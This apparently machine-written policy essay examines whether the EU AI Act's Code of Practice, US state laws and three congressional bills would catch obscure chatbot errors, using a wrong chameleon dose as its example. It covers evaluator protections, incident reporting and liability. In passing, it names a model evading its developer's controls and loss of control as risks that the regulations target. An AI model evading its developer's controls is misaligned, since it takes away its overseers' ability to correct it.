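The EU's Code of Practice offers independent evaluators some protection. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code promise to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases.

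These promises cover evaluators the company selects under its own published criteria and gives access to study large-scale risks. Lawmakers could extend the protection to anyone who tests in good faith. That would cost governments little, but companies would have to handle more test traffic and distinguish researchers from attackers.

The main danger of a broader rule is that an attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Conditions like those in the Code would let a company act against someone who caused damage, but perhaps only afterwards. Legal protection also doesn't give anyone a reason to test reptile medicine. It would mostly help organisations that already want to run large tests.

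### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and signing the voluntary Code is one way to meet them. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

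The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must also look for others. They start from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, mental health, the environment and "non-human welfare", which might cover a model's advice on treating reptiles.

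However, the Code covers only "systemic" risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on those models. The risk of a wrong chameleon dose fails at least two of these conditions, because much weaker chatbots can also get a dose wrong and the death of one chameleon a year does not significantly affect the EU market.

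The Code also requires "open-ended testing", partly to find unexpected behaviours. This is close to a duty to look for faults nobody has named, but the testing is meant to improve understanding of a systemic risk that the company has already identified. A company studying loss of control, for example, must allow for unexpected findings, but it does not have to explore an unrelated subject such as reptile medicine.

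Signatories must use independent external evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. They are also exempt if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the systemic risk they assess and experience in testing models. The AI Office's workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, also covers their qualifications and independence. Such standards keep out incompetent testers, but also most people who know an obscure domain, unless they join a qualified team.

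The Code makes limited use of random selection. It requires each company to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The samples help the office check how the company ran its tests, but they can't reveal a subject the tests left out.

Companies must also report serious incidents, within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a person's death, or within 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Harm to one chameleon probably wouldn't count as serious harm to property. Even if it did, nobody would tell the company that its model was involved.

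Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and firms that build on a model have a separate channel, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai. A wrong answer is not in itself a breach of these rules. The maker of a veterinary scribe could complain if the model's developer had supplied inadequate technical documents, but that complaint might not lead anyone to check the dose.

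The office would struggle to police small domains even if the law covered them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The independent experts who led drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit.

### Would the proposed US bills reach obscure faults?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House has told developers of frontier models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Three major proposals are before Congress, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

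| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

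These powers are designed for dangerous models, and an error in reptile medicine doesn't make a whole model dangerous. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs lists the SAFE AI Act's concerns as public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators inside a company might come across an obscure fault, but they would have more urgent things to look for. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could add its own requirement to test neglected domains.

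Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Everyday faults can fall far below such a threshold. For example, a chatbot that killed one $2,000 chameleon a year would cause only a tiny fraction of the required damage.

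A high threshold is reasonable for blocking a model, since withdrawing a useful chatbot over one painkiller would do more harm than good. The same threshold becomes a problem if it also determines what evaluators look for and report. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of a listed kind. A bill could also require evaluators to report other, lesser faults to the developer, and the developer to record what it did about them.

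### Who answers for a fault nobody considered?

Neither the Code nor the three US proposals clearly require a developer to look for the chameleon error before release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should decide who oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risks. A company could follow all of that advice without making anyone responsible for errors about reptile medicine.

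Liability rules determine who must pay for the harm after an injury or loss. CSET notes that liability could encourage developers to test more thoroughly, but that harm from AI output is hard to quantify and companies might still keep their testing practices secret.

Two US proposals would make it easier to hold developers liable. The SAFE AI Act would make them responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The chameleon's owner is a third party because the vet was using the chatbot, but a court might not regard a wrong answer as an action by the model. The owner would have a clearer case against the developer of an agent that ordered and dispensed the overdose itself.

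Liability works poorly for faults that nobody notices. Even an owner who knew the chatbot had played a part would be unlikely to sue over $2,000. A developer that expects no claims has little financial reason to test. If claims became common, the developer's cheapest response might be to warn users to check every dose, which would protect the developer more than the animals.

Several parties could have prevented the chameleon's death. The vet could have checked the dose in a reference book. A firm that sells a veterinary scribe can't reasonably claim that it never considered veterinary medicine, so it should pay vets to test the product. The developer of a general chatbot can't foresee every question, but it invites questions on every subject and earns money from the answers. It is fair to hold the developer responsible for the chatbot's general habits, such as borrowing doses, and for giving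 people a workable way to report errors.

A developer is much more clearly responsible for a fault once someone has sent it a documented report, because it then knows about the fault and only it can correct the model. Before that, a law could reasonably require the developer to show that it had searched beyond its own list of risks, for example by testing randomly drawn domains, but not that it had found every error.
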